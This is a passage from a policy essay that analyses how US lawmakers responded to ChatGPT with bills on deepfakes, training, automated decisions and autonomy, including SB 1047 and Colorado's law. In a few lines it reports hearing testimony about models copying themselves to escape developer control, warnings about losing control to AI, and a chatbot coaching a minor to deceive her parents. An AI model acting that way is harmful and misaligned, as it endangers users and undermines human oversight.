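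In March 2024 Klobuchar and the Republican senator Lisa Murkowski introduced a successor to the REAL Act, which until then had attracted only Democratic support, according to Alder of FedScoop. The new bill added audio and exempted minor edits such as cropping, according to Murkowski's office in *Murkowski, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Require Transparency in Political Ads* (2024). It did not add text, so this line of bills still dealt only with what people see and hear.

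### Image generators, cloned voices and an election

Comparing 2022 with 2023 can't isolate ChatGPT's effect, because too much else changed around the same time. The image generator Stable Diffusion became freely available in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. Voice cloning also improved quickly. By May 2023, AI tools could produce cloned voices and highly realistic images, video and audio in seconds, at minimal cost, according to the Associated Press' *AI presents political peril for 2024 with threat to mislead voters* (2023). One of the six new content bills, the Candidate Voice Fraud Prohibition Act, carried a penalty of up to two years in prison, according to Kuckuk's *The Federal and State Legislative Landscape on the Use of AI* (2025). It deals only with imitations of a candidate's voice, so voice cloning could have prompted it even without ChatGPT.

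The election calendar also complicates the comparison. The 117th Congress opened just after one presidential election and ended well before the next, so concern about deepfakes of candidates was probably low. Using it as the baseline makes the increase in 2023 look larger. The previous Congress, which sat in 2019 and 2020, is a fairer comparison. Its members introduced at least four bills on deepfakes, including the one that became the IOGAN Act.

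State bills followed a similar timeline. For 2023, Rogers listed almost 300 relevant AI bills and found 34 on deepfakes across eleven states and Congress. For 2024, BSA counted more than 300 state deepfake bills. The two counts used different methods, so the real increase was probably smaller than the gap between them, but the timing fits an approaching election better than the launch of ChatGPT.

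One way to reduce the problem is to look for features that ChatGPT had at its release and that image and voice generators lacked, namely written answers and conversation. Of the six new content bills, the three about elections leave out text, while Ricketts's watermarking bill, the AI Disclosure Act and the AI Labeling Act include it. No bill on Lenhart's list for the previous Congress would have required a label on text written by AI.

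Machines could already write fluently during that Congress. OpenAI had released GPT-3, an earlier language model, in 2020, but most of its users were software developers. Bills to label AI-written text appeared only after the public could use such a model through a simple chat page. This timing fits the hypothesis better than anything in the history of the deepfake bills. But ChatGPT was also free and better at following instructions than GPT-3 had been in 2020, so the chat page may not have made the difference.

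## What lawmakers said they were responding to

Senator Barry Finegold drafted his Massachusetts bill with ChatGPT to show how powerful the technology was and why the state should regulate it, according to Governing's *Massachusetts Lawmaker Uses ChatGPT to Draft Bill Limiting Its Use*. Finegold estimates in Governing's *Lawmakers Experiment With ChatGPT to Write Bills* that the program got his team 70 per cent of the way through drafting the bill. At times it refused to draft the bill or stopped partway through. His office said ChatGPT defined a key term, expanded on the operating standards and clarified how companies would register with the attorney general, so some of the bill's requirements probably came from the chatbot.

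"The most important thing is to have a watermark," Finegold said, to show people that AI had written a text. New York City's education department had recently blocked ChatGPT on its devices and networks, partly because of concerns about learning, and Finegold thought a watermark would have prevented the ban. Andrew Sellars, a law professor at Boston University, saw no technical way to do what the bill proposed, as Li reports in *State Senator drafts legislation to regulate tools like ChatGPT*. Finegold's account fits the pattern the hypothesis predicts, in which a legislator tries the chatbot, worries about the text it produces, and writes a rule about text. But in the same interview he gave a second reason, comparing ChatGPT to Facebook, which he thought government had failed to restrain in time.

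Statements like these are good evidence of what caught a lawmaker's attention, but weaker evidence of why a bill regulates one thing and not another. ChatGPT was in the news, so a sponsor could mention it to win coverage for a bill drafted for other reasons. One way to check is to compare the reason a lawmaker gave with what the bill would have required. Finegold's watermark requirement matches the reason he gave, but some other lawmakers who used ChatGPT proposed measures that had little to do with its output.

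On 26 January 2023, Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced a resolution written by ChatGPT. It was the first AI-focused measure of the new Congress, according to *Introduction of First-Ever AI-Generated Federal Legislation* (Akin Gump, 2023). The full text, included in *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (Ted Lieu's office, 2023), supports Congress in making the development and deployment of AI safe, ethical and respectful of rights and privacy. It does not mention chatbots, labels or generated text. Lieu had asked ChatGPT only for a resolution expressing general support for Congress to focus on AI, so its breadth is weak evidence of his own priorities.

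In a newspaper article that week, Lieu called for a new agency to regulate AI. He had ChatGPT write the opening, which described autonomous weapons roaming the streets, biased decisions and cyberattacks, according to Roll Call's *Lieu, Auchincloss boldly go where AI so far has not* (2023). The risks he cited included self-driving vehicles and facial recognition, according to his office. One of the first members of Congress to legislate with ChatGPT therefore wanted to regulate AI in general, including systems that act in the physical world. Lieu may not be typical, since he was one of only three members with a computer science degree.

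Representative Jake Auchincloss of Massachusetts also used ChatGPT that week to write a one-minute floor speech. In it, he promoted a joint AI research centre with Israel and proposed no regulation.

### A cloned voice in the Senate

*Oversight of A.I* (2024), published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, is the best record of what senators were thinking. It is the transcript of a hearing that the committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held on 16 May 2023. The hearing opened with a recording of what sounded like the chair, Richard Blumenthal, warning about disinformation and biased algorithms. Blumenthal then explained that voice-cloning software trained on his floor speeches had produced the audio, and that ChatGPT had written the words when asked how he would open the hearing.

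Blumenthal said he had wondered what would have happened if the speech had endorsed Vladimir Putin's leadership or Ukraine surrendering. A member of his staff could have written such a speech without AI, but people would have believed it because of the cloned voice. Although the demonstration used a chatbot, it mostly illustrated the danger of deepfakes.

Three other senators described what they or their staff had produced with AI tools.

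| Senator | What they tried | Concern they raised |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Blumenthal | An opening statement in a cloned voice | Impersonation |
| Marsha Blackburn | A song in the style of Garth Brooks | Training on artists' work without consent or payment |
| Amy Klobuchar | A tweet about queues at a polling place | False voting information |
| Mazie Hirono | A speech in her own style, and a song in the style of the band BTS | Fake pictures and quotations of politicians |

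Blackburn's example fits poorly with the hypothesis that people who type prompts think about outputs and forget about training, because some outputs lead users to ask about training. When the song came back sounding like a version of one she knew, she asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to commit to not training models on copyrighted songs without the artists' consent.

Senator Klobuchar found that ChatGPT could produce dangerous text, but this did not change what her bill on political advertisements covered. Her team asked ChatGPT for a tweet telling voters where to go if there were long lines at a church in Bloomington, Minnesota, and the reply sent them to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street. She told the hearing that Congress would have to deal with false information about polling places as well as with images of candidates. Yet the REAL Political Advertisements Act, which she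 had just introduced, covered only images and video, and its 2024 successor did not cover text either.

Other remarks support the weaker claim that ChatGPT drew attention to AI. Senator Josh Hawley said that Congress could not have held the hearing a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Senator Alex Padilla came close to stating the hypothesis. He said that generative AI's user interface and outputs had made it feel "very tangible" to ordinary people, and he warned colleagues not to lose sight of other kinds of AI. His warning shows that at least one senator saw the risk of a narrow focus, but it does not show that his colleagues had focused too narrowly.

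### What the witnesses asked for

Senator John Kennedy asked each of the three witnesses for two or three specific rules. None of them made labels on generated content their main proposal.

Altman wanted a new agency to license the most capable models. He also wanted independent audits and safety tests that a model would have to pass before deployment, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law should define the models it covered, Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing used in training, but he preferred one based on abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents.

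Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The riskiest uses would face the strictest rules, including impact assessments. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry, wanted products to undergo a safety review, like the one for new medicines, before they reached 100 million people. He also proposed more money for safety research and an agency with the power to recall products.

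The witnesses also supported disclosure. Montgomery said that people should know when they are dealing with AI, and Altman thought that generated images should be identified as such. Hirono replied that Congress didn't "need an entire licensing scheme" for that. Her remark suggests that labelling bills were popular partly because a sponsor could write one without designing a new agency.

Still, the witnesses' broader ideas had some effect. Blumenthal and Hawley later proposed a licensing framework that resembles what Altman and Marcus asked for, although it never became law.

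### Warnings about systems that act

Marcus raised AI agents three times. In his opening statement he described Auto-GPT, a program that let a language model access the internet directly and write source code. Outside developers had built it within weeks of OpenAI releasing plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other services. He later told Hirono that Auto-GPT frightened him and that an outside agency should check such products for cybersecurity risks before release. Near the end he asked whether society would want AI systems to be able to order equipment or chemicals online.

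No senator asked a follow-up question about AI systems that act on their own. After the opening statements, Blumenthal asked about accuracy and "nutrition labels" for AI. Hirono, running out of time, turned to IBM's proposal. When Marcus mentioned ordering chemicals, Blumenthal turned to the danger of people manipulating AI to do harm. Hawley's list of risks at the end of the hearing covered jobs, privacy, manipulation and elections, but not systems that act on their own.

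Senators did show interest in autonomy more broadly. Lindsey Graham asked whether AI could let a drone choose its own target, and Altman said that it could but that "we shouldn't allow that". Ossoff asked whether the law should forbid a dangerous capability or only its use, and Altman favoured limits on both. But weapons were already a familiar subject, while Auto-GPT was a few weeks old. Marcus himself placed machines with "a larger footprint on the world" mainly in the future. A chatbot may have narrowed the senators' idea of AI, but their silence about agents fits at least as well with the view that agents seemed a distant problem.

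Marcus also described harmful conversations. In one, a language model had apparently played a part in a person's suicide. In another, a system coached a user posing as a 13-year-old on how to deceive her parents so that she could travel with a 31-year-old man. Ossoff warned Altman to get well ahead of the issue of children's safety. The subcommittee heard all this two months before senators narrowed the Kids Online Safety Act in a way that probably excluded chatbots.

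### The AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, thought that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*. In the autumn of 2023, he and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young organised nine private discussions called AI Insight Forums. More than 150 experts took part, according to the roadmap for legislation that the four senators later published as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. One forum covered elections and democracy, and others covered the workforce, high-impact uses such as lending and health care, privacy and liability, and national security.

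The eighth forum, on 6 December 2023, dealt with long-term risks. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer listed as one pressing issue how advanced AI systems would interact with each other as they received "less and less supervision". He also asked what breakthrough might come after "large language models like ChatGPT", so he did not think of AI as only a chatbot.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told senators in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) that companies were trying to build "systems that can plan, act, and pursue long-term goals". He proposed requiring developers of potentially catastrophic systems to demonstrate safety before fully training them, and giving regulators an off-switch. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon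 to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI.

In their roadmap, the senators promoted watermarking but mostly recommended studying software autonomy. On elections, they urged committees and companies to "advance effective watermarking" of AI-generated material. On autonomy, they asked committees to evaluate "whether there is a need for best practices" on how much automation suits a task and when to keep a human involved. They also recognised that varying degrees of autonomy make it difficult to assign legal liability, and suggested that committees consider whether to clarify the liability standards.

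By the end of 2023, the Senate's leaders on AI had heard clear warnings about systems that act with little supervision, so the chatbot interface can't have kept them unaware of the idea. But they heard about it mostly in discussions of weapons and of machines more capable than people, and much less as a problem with ordinary software that might soon send emails or place orders.

### Regret about social media

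Lawmakers most readily compared AI to social media. At the May hearing, at least six senators said Congress had acted too late on social media or should learn from its mistakes there. "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," Blumenthal said. State legislators felt much the same way, according to Axios and *State AI Regulations* (Culhane and Izaguirre, 2024).

This regret explains the lawmakers' hurry better than the content of their bills. Senators drew different lessons from the same failure. Peter Welch wanted a new agency, Padilla wanted companies to invest more in languages other than English, and Graham wanted people to be able to sue. The regret accounts well for S.1993, the bill on Section 230 immunity for generative AI. Graham described a mother who could not sue a social media company after bullying on its app led to her child's suicide, and asked the witnesses whether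 they agreed that this should not happen again. Hawley said it would be "easy" for Congress to declare that Section 230 did not apply to generative AI, and he and Blumenthal introduced S.1993 the next month. The bill's definition refers to prompts, but its purpose came from a long-running argument about online platforms.

Altman objected to the comparison, calling ChatGPT a "single-player experience" because a person uses it alone and anything false it writes still has to spread by other means. If legislators had accepted this, they might have paid more attention to what happens between a user and a chatbot.

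### Deepfakes of politicians

Deepfakes explain the content bills better than social media does, because the bills emphasize pictures, video and voices. "Penalties for deepfakes is the hot topic," Craig Albright of BSA told Axios in early 2024.

Politicians also had a personal stake in regulating deepfakes. Hirono mentioned a widely shared fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest, and then the possibility of false statements "attributed to any one of us". Any legislator could be the target of an election deepfake, but few expect a hiring algorithm to reject them. Self-interest cannot fully explain the deepfake bills, though, because many dealt with sexual images, and most victims of those are not politicians.

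Culhane and Izaguirre credit ChatGPT's release with drawing policymakers' attention to AI, but say concern about deepfakes grew later, as the 2024 elections approached. By their count, 15 states enacted 20 AI laws in 2023. Eight regulated the government's own use of AI, and only three limited AI in campaign communications. In 2024, legislators in 20 states had introduced bills on campaign deepfakes by 26 January.

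BSA's staff noticed that states were copying from one another. This helps explain the number of deepfake bills, but not why the first drafter chose the subject.

### Committees and free speech

Klobuchar said at the May hearing that she was speaking partly as chair of the Rules Committee, which oversees elections, and that her work there included dealing with election misinformation. Other senators approached AI through their committee work. Chris Coons, who chaired the subcommittee on intellectual property, announced hearings on patents and copyright. Blumenthal had received classified briefings on AI as a member of the Armed Services Committee, but set national security aside for the day.

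A bill about software that shops, writes code and sends messages might concern several committees, any of which could delay it, whereas a bill about campaign advertisements clearly belonged to one. The working group acknowledged that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee", and Schumer's forums were an attempt to work around this. The roadmap still referred nearly every subject back to "the relevant committees".

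Jurisdiction is therefore a good explanation for the narrow federal election bills and a plausible one for the lack of bills on agents. It does not explain why the election bills left out text, because the Rules Committee could have considered a false tweet about a polling place as easily as a false video of a candidate.

Lawmakers said less about free speech. Senators barely discussed it in May 2023, but the working group mentioned the First Amendment in its recommendations on false election content and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses. This suggests that free speech concerns limited how legislators wrote content rules more than they motivated those rules. Such concerns would have pushed drafters away from regulating content as well as towards requiring labels.

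### What companies wanted

The technology industry may also have influenced lawmakers. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six hearings that the Judiciary subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. The great majority of the 21 witnesses represented the industry, and Leach argues that the witnesses shaped how legislators understood AI and which kinds of regulation seemed reasonable.

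Companies' own proposals mostly focused on things other than content, which suggests that they did not steer Congress towards it. IBM asked for rules on uses, OpenAI asked for licences for powerful models, and BSA wanted impact assessments for AI that helps make important decisions. In Europe, Google, Microsoft and others pressed for duties to fall on businesses that build on a general-purpose model, not on the model's provider, according to *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023). Such pressure could help explain why few American bills regulated training, but it does not explain the bills against deepfakes well.

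Companies that endorse regulation in public testimony may still lobby privately against specific bills. Blumenthal said as he closed the May hearing that many industries tell Congress they are "all in favor of rules, but not those rules", and then object to every rule it proposes. He thought the witnesses at the hearing were sincere.

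## Bills that reached training, decisions or autonomy

A few measures from 2023 and 2024 regulated things no ChatGPT user could see, such as a training run or a lender's decision. They can't refute the hypothesis on their own, because it concerns how often legislators chose to regulate each kind of thing. They can refute a stronger version, in which legislators who first met AI as a chatbot could not think of it as anything else. How strongly they count against the weaker version depends on their origins. The models behind chatbots prompted some of the rules on training, while the rules on decisions mostly continued older work.

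### What SB 1047 required before training began

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, is the strongest single piece of evidence against the hypothesis. It covered models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (additions, multiplications and similar steps) and cost more than $100 million. The number of operations measures how much calculation went into training a model, regardless of the computers' speed.

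The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) also regulated large computing clusters, which it defined partly by a theoretical capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size would need about eleven and a half days at full capacity to reach the bill's training threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and real clusters run well below full capacity. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the best model available in ChatGPT in 2023, took roughly a fifth of that threshold. The bill would therefore not have covered the chatbot that legislators had been using, and it probably covered no model on the market when it passed.

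Before beginning the initial training, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, halting the training, the model, and every derivative under the developer's control. This duty would not have covered copies that other people had downloaded and ran themselves. The developer would also have needed protection against theft and misuse of the model, and a written safety protocol that set out how it would test for dangerous abilities and when it would use the shutdown. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify their customers and assess whether they meant to train a covered model.

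The final text addresses systems that act on their own. One of its four kinds of "critical harm" is mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acts with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This harm counts only if the same conduct by a human would be a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. For another kind, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the drafters distinguished a model that conducts the attack from one that gives someone precise instructions for it, and covered both.

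Other provisions were also relevant to agents. Developers would have had 72 hours to report certain safety incidents, including a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. They would have had to take reasonable care that a model's actions could be traced back to it. The safety protocol would have had to explain how testing dealt with later modifications, which the bill defined to include giving the model access to tools, the step that turns a language model into an agent.

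By contrast, little of the bill dealt with what a model writes. The bill excluded harm from information in a model's output if an ordinary person could reasonably find the same information elsewhere.

SB 1047 clearly covered more than text output, but it regulated autonomy only where it might lead to catastrophe. A warehouse agent that mistakenly ordered ten thousand pallets of printer paper would do far less than $500 million in damage, and the bill would not have required a person to approve the order. The bill's duties also depended on a very expensive training run, so they would not have applied to an agent built on a cheaper model.

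ChatGPT may still have contributed to the bill. The bill's findings mention "new advances in generative artificial intelligence", but as a source of benefits such as better medicine and wildfire forecasting, and they attribute the dangers to future development. Language models had also made it easier to believe the assumption behind the bill's threshold, that more computing would produce more powerful systems. If ChatGPT helped in this way, it drew attention to AI without focusing that attention on outputs.

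### Newsom's reasons for the veto

The bill passed the Assembly on 28 August 2024 and the Senate a day later, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) is mostly an argument about what the law should regulate.

He objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

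The point about smaller models is a good one, because computing power is a crude measure of danger. SB 1047 would have partly addressed this by having a state agency update the computing threshold every year from 2027, but the $100 million floor would have stayed. The complaint about basic functions is weaker. The bill would have required the same precautions whether customers used a model to plan holidays or to run a power station, but harmless uses don't remove a model's dangerous abilities, which developers would have had to test for.

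Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that it might need its own rules if Congress did nothing. But he wanted any such rules to be based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills he had signed in the previous 30 days on "specific, known risks", including deepfakes.

Economic interests probably also mattered. In his veto message, Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Matt Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, reports strong resistance to the bill in Silicon Valley, including from OpenAI.

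Because of the veto, California's 2024 laws don't show everything its legislators wanted to regulate. The legislature approved both rules on generated content and a requirement for safety tests before training, but the governor signed several of the content bills and vetoed the testing requirement. A preference for addressing harms that had already happened favours content rules with or without a chat window, because voters had seen deepfakes but had not seen a model cause mass casualties.

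### Licences, reports and training data

The federal proposals on models have closer ties to ChatGPT. In September 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a law that would require companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body and obtain licences. It gave GPT-4 as its example of such a model. It would also have covered models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition, and it called for watermarks on deepfakes. Having seen what a chatbot could do, the two senators put licensing first in their proposal and labels further down. They did not turn the framework into a bill in that Congress.

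President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold before SB 1047 did. It required companies training models above that threshold to tell the federal government about the training, their measures to protect the finished model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. The order set a much lower threshold, 10<sup>23</sup> operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Such a model need not hold a conversation or produce readable prose, so the chatbot interface does not explain that rule well. SB 1047's description of a computing cluster also matches the order's, which suggests that California's drafters borrowed from it.

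The thresholds were temporary, pending a decision by the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did not need Congress to agree because the order was not a statute.

Three other measures concerned the data used in training:

- The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer introduced in December 2023, would have had the Federal Trade Commission set rules on what developers must disclose about their training data, their models' limitations and their testing.
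- The Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, which Representative Adam Schiff introduced in April 2024, would have required a summary of the copyrighted works in a training dataset. Companies would have had to file it with the Copyright Office at least 30 days before releasing a new generative system.
- California's AB 2013, which Newsom signed the day before he vetoed SB 1047, makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover, among other things, whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information.

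None of these three bills would have stopped a company from training a model or required a safety test first. They called for disclosure, mostly for the benefit of people whose work or personal details the companies had used. Generative products evidently influenced all three. Two apply only to generative AI, and Eshoo and Beyer's bill measured a developer's reach partly by its monthly users and the number of outputs its model produced.

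These bills still count against part of the hypothesis, which predicts that people who type prompts will neglect training. Copyright gave legislators a reason to trace outputs back to the training data, as in Senator Blackburn's complaint about the imitation Garth Brooks song, and organised musicians, authors and actors pressed the point. No comparable group pressed for safety testing during training.

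### How Colorado chose decisions over content

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) became a law about automated decisions, but the version introduced in April 2024 was broader and had three main parts. The first concerned discrimination by "high-risk" systems. The second would have required developers of general-purpose models to document their training, summarise the content they trained on and adopt a copyright policy. The third would have required developers to mark synthetic content, including text, in a form that machines could detect, and businesses to tell consumers that AI had made it.

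The Colorado General Assembly removed the second and third parts, the duties on models and content, before enacting the bill that May, and kept the duties on decisions. Both removed parts resembled Europe's AI Act. The duties on content even required, as the Act does, that marking methods be "effective, interoperable, robust, and reliable". Europe had added its rules for general-purpose models in response to ChatGPT. Colorado's legislators may have made the cuts to shrink an ambitious bill late in the session, but they probably would not have chosen these cuts if they had been fixated on generated content.

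The law that remained defined a high-risk system as one that makes, or is a "substantial factor" in making, a "consequential decision", meaning one that significantly affects a person's access to, or the cost of, things like a job, a loan, housing, insurance or health care. Developers and deployers both had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme, assess each system every year, and tell people before using AI to decide about them. Someone who received an adverse decision could get the main reasons, correct wrong data and appeal. A short separate section required businesses to tell consumers when they were dealing with AI, unless this was obvious.

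The definition appears to exempt chatbots. It excludes technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to give information, make recommendations or answer questions, if a use policy forbids discriminatory or harmful content. This clause was not in the bill as introduced. It appears in a Senate amendment, the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Second Reading Amendment L 003* (2024), at the end of a list that also includes calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers.

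The exemption has almost no effect, because it doesn't cover a chatbot that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one, and a system that does neither isn't high-risk anyway. With or without the clause, the high-risk rules don't apply when a landlord uses a chatbot to answer questions about parking, but they do apply when the landlord pastes in twenty applications and asks it to recommend a tenant. The clause was probably meant to reassure the companies that make chatbots.

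The enacted definition covered chatbots more easily than the introduced one, which was limited to systems specifically developed and marketed, or substantially modified, for consequential decisions. The introduced definition would usually have excluded a general chatbot. Legislators covered the landlord's improvised use by changing the test to what a system does "when deployed". They had considered chatbots and treated them as one more tool that could influence a decision.

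### Colorado's delays and replacement

Colorado's high-risk rules never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, according to the National Law Review. The legislature postponed that date to 30 June 2026 in a special session in August 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the law in April 2026, and the US Justice Department also challenged it.

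Before any court ruled, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the new law as narrower and says it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data and produces an output used to "make, guide or assist" a consequential decision, if the output matters to the result. Deployers must give notice beforehand. After an adverse outcome, they must explain the decision and the technology's part in it, and people can ask how to correct inaccurate data. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the replacement removed many of the original's important safety and testing requirements.

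*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general scheduled a hearing on proposed rules for 26 October and that enforcement was suspended after xAI sued. Business groups asked for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The proposed rules cover consequential decisions and also chatbots, which legislators had set aside two years earlier.

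### Two federal bills about decisions

In June 2023, Senators Gary Peters, Mike Braun and James Lankford introduced the Transparent Automated Governance (TAG) Act. It would have required federal agencies to tell people when they were interacting with certain automated systems, and when an agency used such a system to make a critical decision about them. Agencies would also have had to let people appeal to a human. Besides chatbots on agency websites, which the rule on interactions would have covered, the bill would have applied to decision-making software that the public never sees.

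Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and others introduced S.3312, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, that November. The bill would have required companies deploying "high-impact" systems, which make decisions about matters such as housing, jobs and credit, to report to the Commerce Department on how they designed the systems and managed their safety. "Critical-impact" systems, such as those that run critical infrastructure or identify people biometrically without their consent, would have faced stricter rules, including self-certification against federal standards. The bill would also have required large online platforms to tell users when generative AI had made the material they were viewing.

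Klobuchar had already led the REAL Political Advertisements Act, so she worked on both a content bill and a decision bill in the same year, with the same experience of ChatGPT. Her committee work explains this much better than the chatbot interface does, since she chaired the committee on elections and sat on the one that handled S.3312.

Bills on automated decisions, as a group, are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than Colorado's amendments might suggest, because they descend from earlier work such as the Algorithmic Accountability Act. Their survival shows that ChatGPT did not push automated decisions off the agenda. ChatGPT could still have had a smaller effect, with legislators new to AI writing about content while those already working on automated decisions carried on.

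### Keeping AI away from nuclear launches

The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act, introduced in April 2023, is the clearest federal example of a bill that regulated an action. Edward Markey sponsored it in the Senate, and Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck sponsored it in the House. It would have barred federal spending on any autonomous weapons system that could launch a nuclear weapon, or select or engage targets for one, without meaningful human control. It defined an autonomous weapons system as one that, once switched on, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

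Most early AI bills lacked a rule like this one, which requires a person to stay in control of what the machine does. Lieu backed it only three months after introducing his ChatGPT-written resolution.

However, the bill is weak evidence of whether the interface led legislators to overlook ordinary agents. People worried about machines starting a nuclear war decades before ChatGPT, and the Defense Department's policy already required a human in the loop. The bill would have turned part of that policy into law. It covered one owner, the US government, and one act that almost nobody wanted to automate. Requiring a human in the loop for commercial software would have been much harder, because companies buy agents so that a person doesn't have to approve each step.

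The bill did not pass, but Congress put a milder version of the idea in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The act states as policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action when carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

### How the measures fared

| Measure | Main regulated object | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Training and the model | Passed; vetoed in September 2024 |
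| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | The model | Not introduced as a bill in the 118th Congress |
| Executive Order 14110 (reporting rules) | Training | Issued in October 2023; revoked in January 2025 |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Information about training | Died in committee |
| Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act | Training data | Died in committee |
| California AB 2013 | Training data | In force since January 2026 |
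| Colorado SB 24-205 | Decisions | Enacted; replaced before its main rules took effect |
| TAG Act | Decisions by federal agencies | Cleared committee; died |
| S.3312 | Decisions | Cleared committee; died |
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act | Actions | Died in committee |

Of the bills listed, only AB 2013 became law and took effect as planned, and it only requires developers to publish a summary. The list is a selection of prominent measures, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. It is consistent with the broader count from 2024, in which deepfake bills became law about three times as often as bills on automated decisions.

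The stronger measures had identifiable opponents. SB 1047 would have imposed costs on the largest AI developers, and Colorado's law on any business that used AI to make important decisions about people. A ban on fake intimate images mostly burdens the people who make and share them, and they don't employ lobbyists. The weaker opposition would have made content laws easier to pass even if AI had reached the public without a chat window.

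Rules on models did better once they required less. California's SB 53 in 2025 and New York's RAISE Act covered parts of SB 1047's subject. In July 2026 Illinois followed with a law requiring large developers to disclose risks and undergo independent audits, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026). Legislators who had focused on models in 2024 got some of what they wanted two years later, while Colorado was cutting back its rules on decisions.

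### Federal efforts to override state laws

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a general law overriding state AI laws. In May 2025, the House approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of them as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it.

The Trump administration has since tried to do something similar without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists its main attempts. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from any state whose AI rules counted as "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed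 policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override one, and no court has yet ruled on the administration's position. The administration's pressure may still have had some effect, since Colorado rewrote its law while the lawsuits were pending, but it was not the only cause, because Polis had wanted changes from the start.

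The proposals in Congress would mainly affect laws about models. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Roll Call, 2026). It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*), but states could have kept regulating how people use AI. A document from Trahan's office indicated that the draft would override AB 2013.

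The same members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Illinois had just enacted similar duties. The bill would leave in place general laws, rules for deployers and users, and protections for minors, so most deepfake laws and laws like Colorado's would probably survive.

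In exchange, the bill would create federal rules for the most capable models. According to a summary of the July version from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), these include a power to restrict a model that poses an imminent risk of catastrophe, with civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. That power over models is stronger than any in SB 1047, whose penalties depended on the cost of training.

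The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It will die on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In a newer summary, dated 19 November, Trahan calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Democrats will control the House from January. The sponsors have not yet settled who would decide which state laws count as more protective.

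## Systems that act, and models used inside companies

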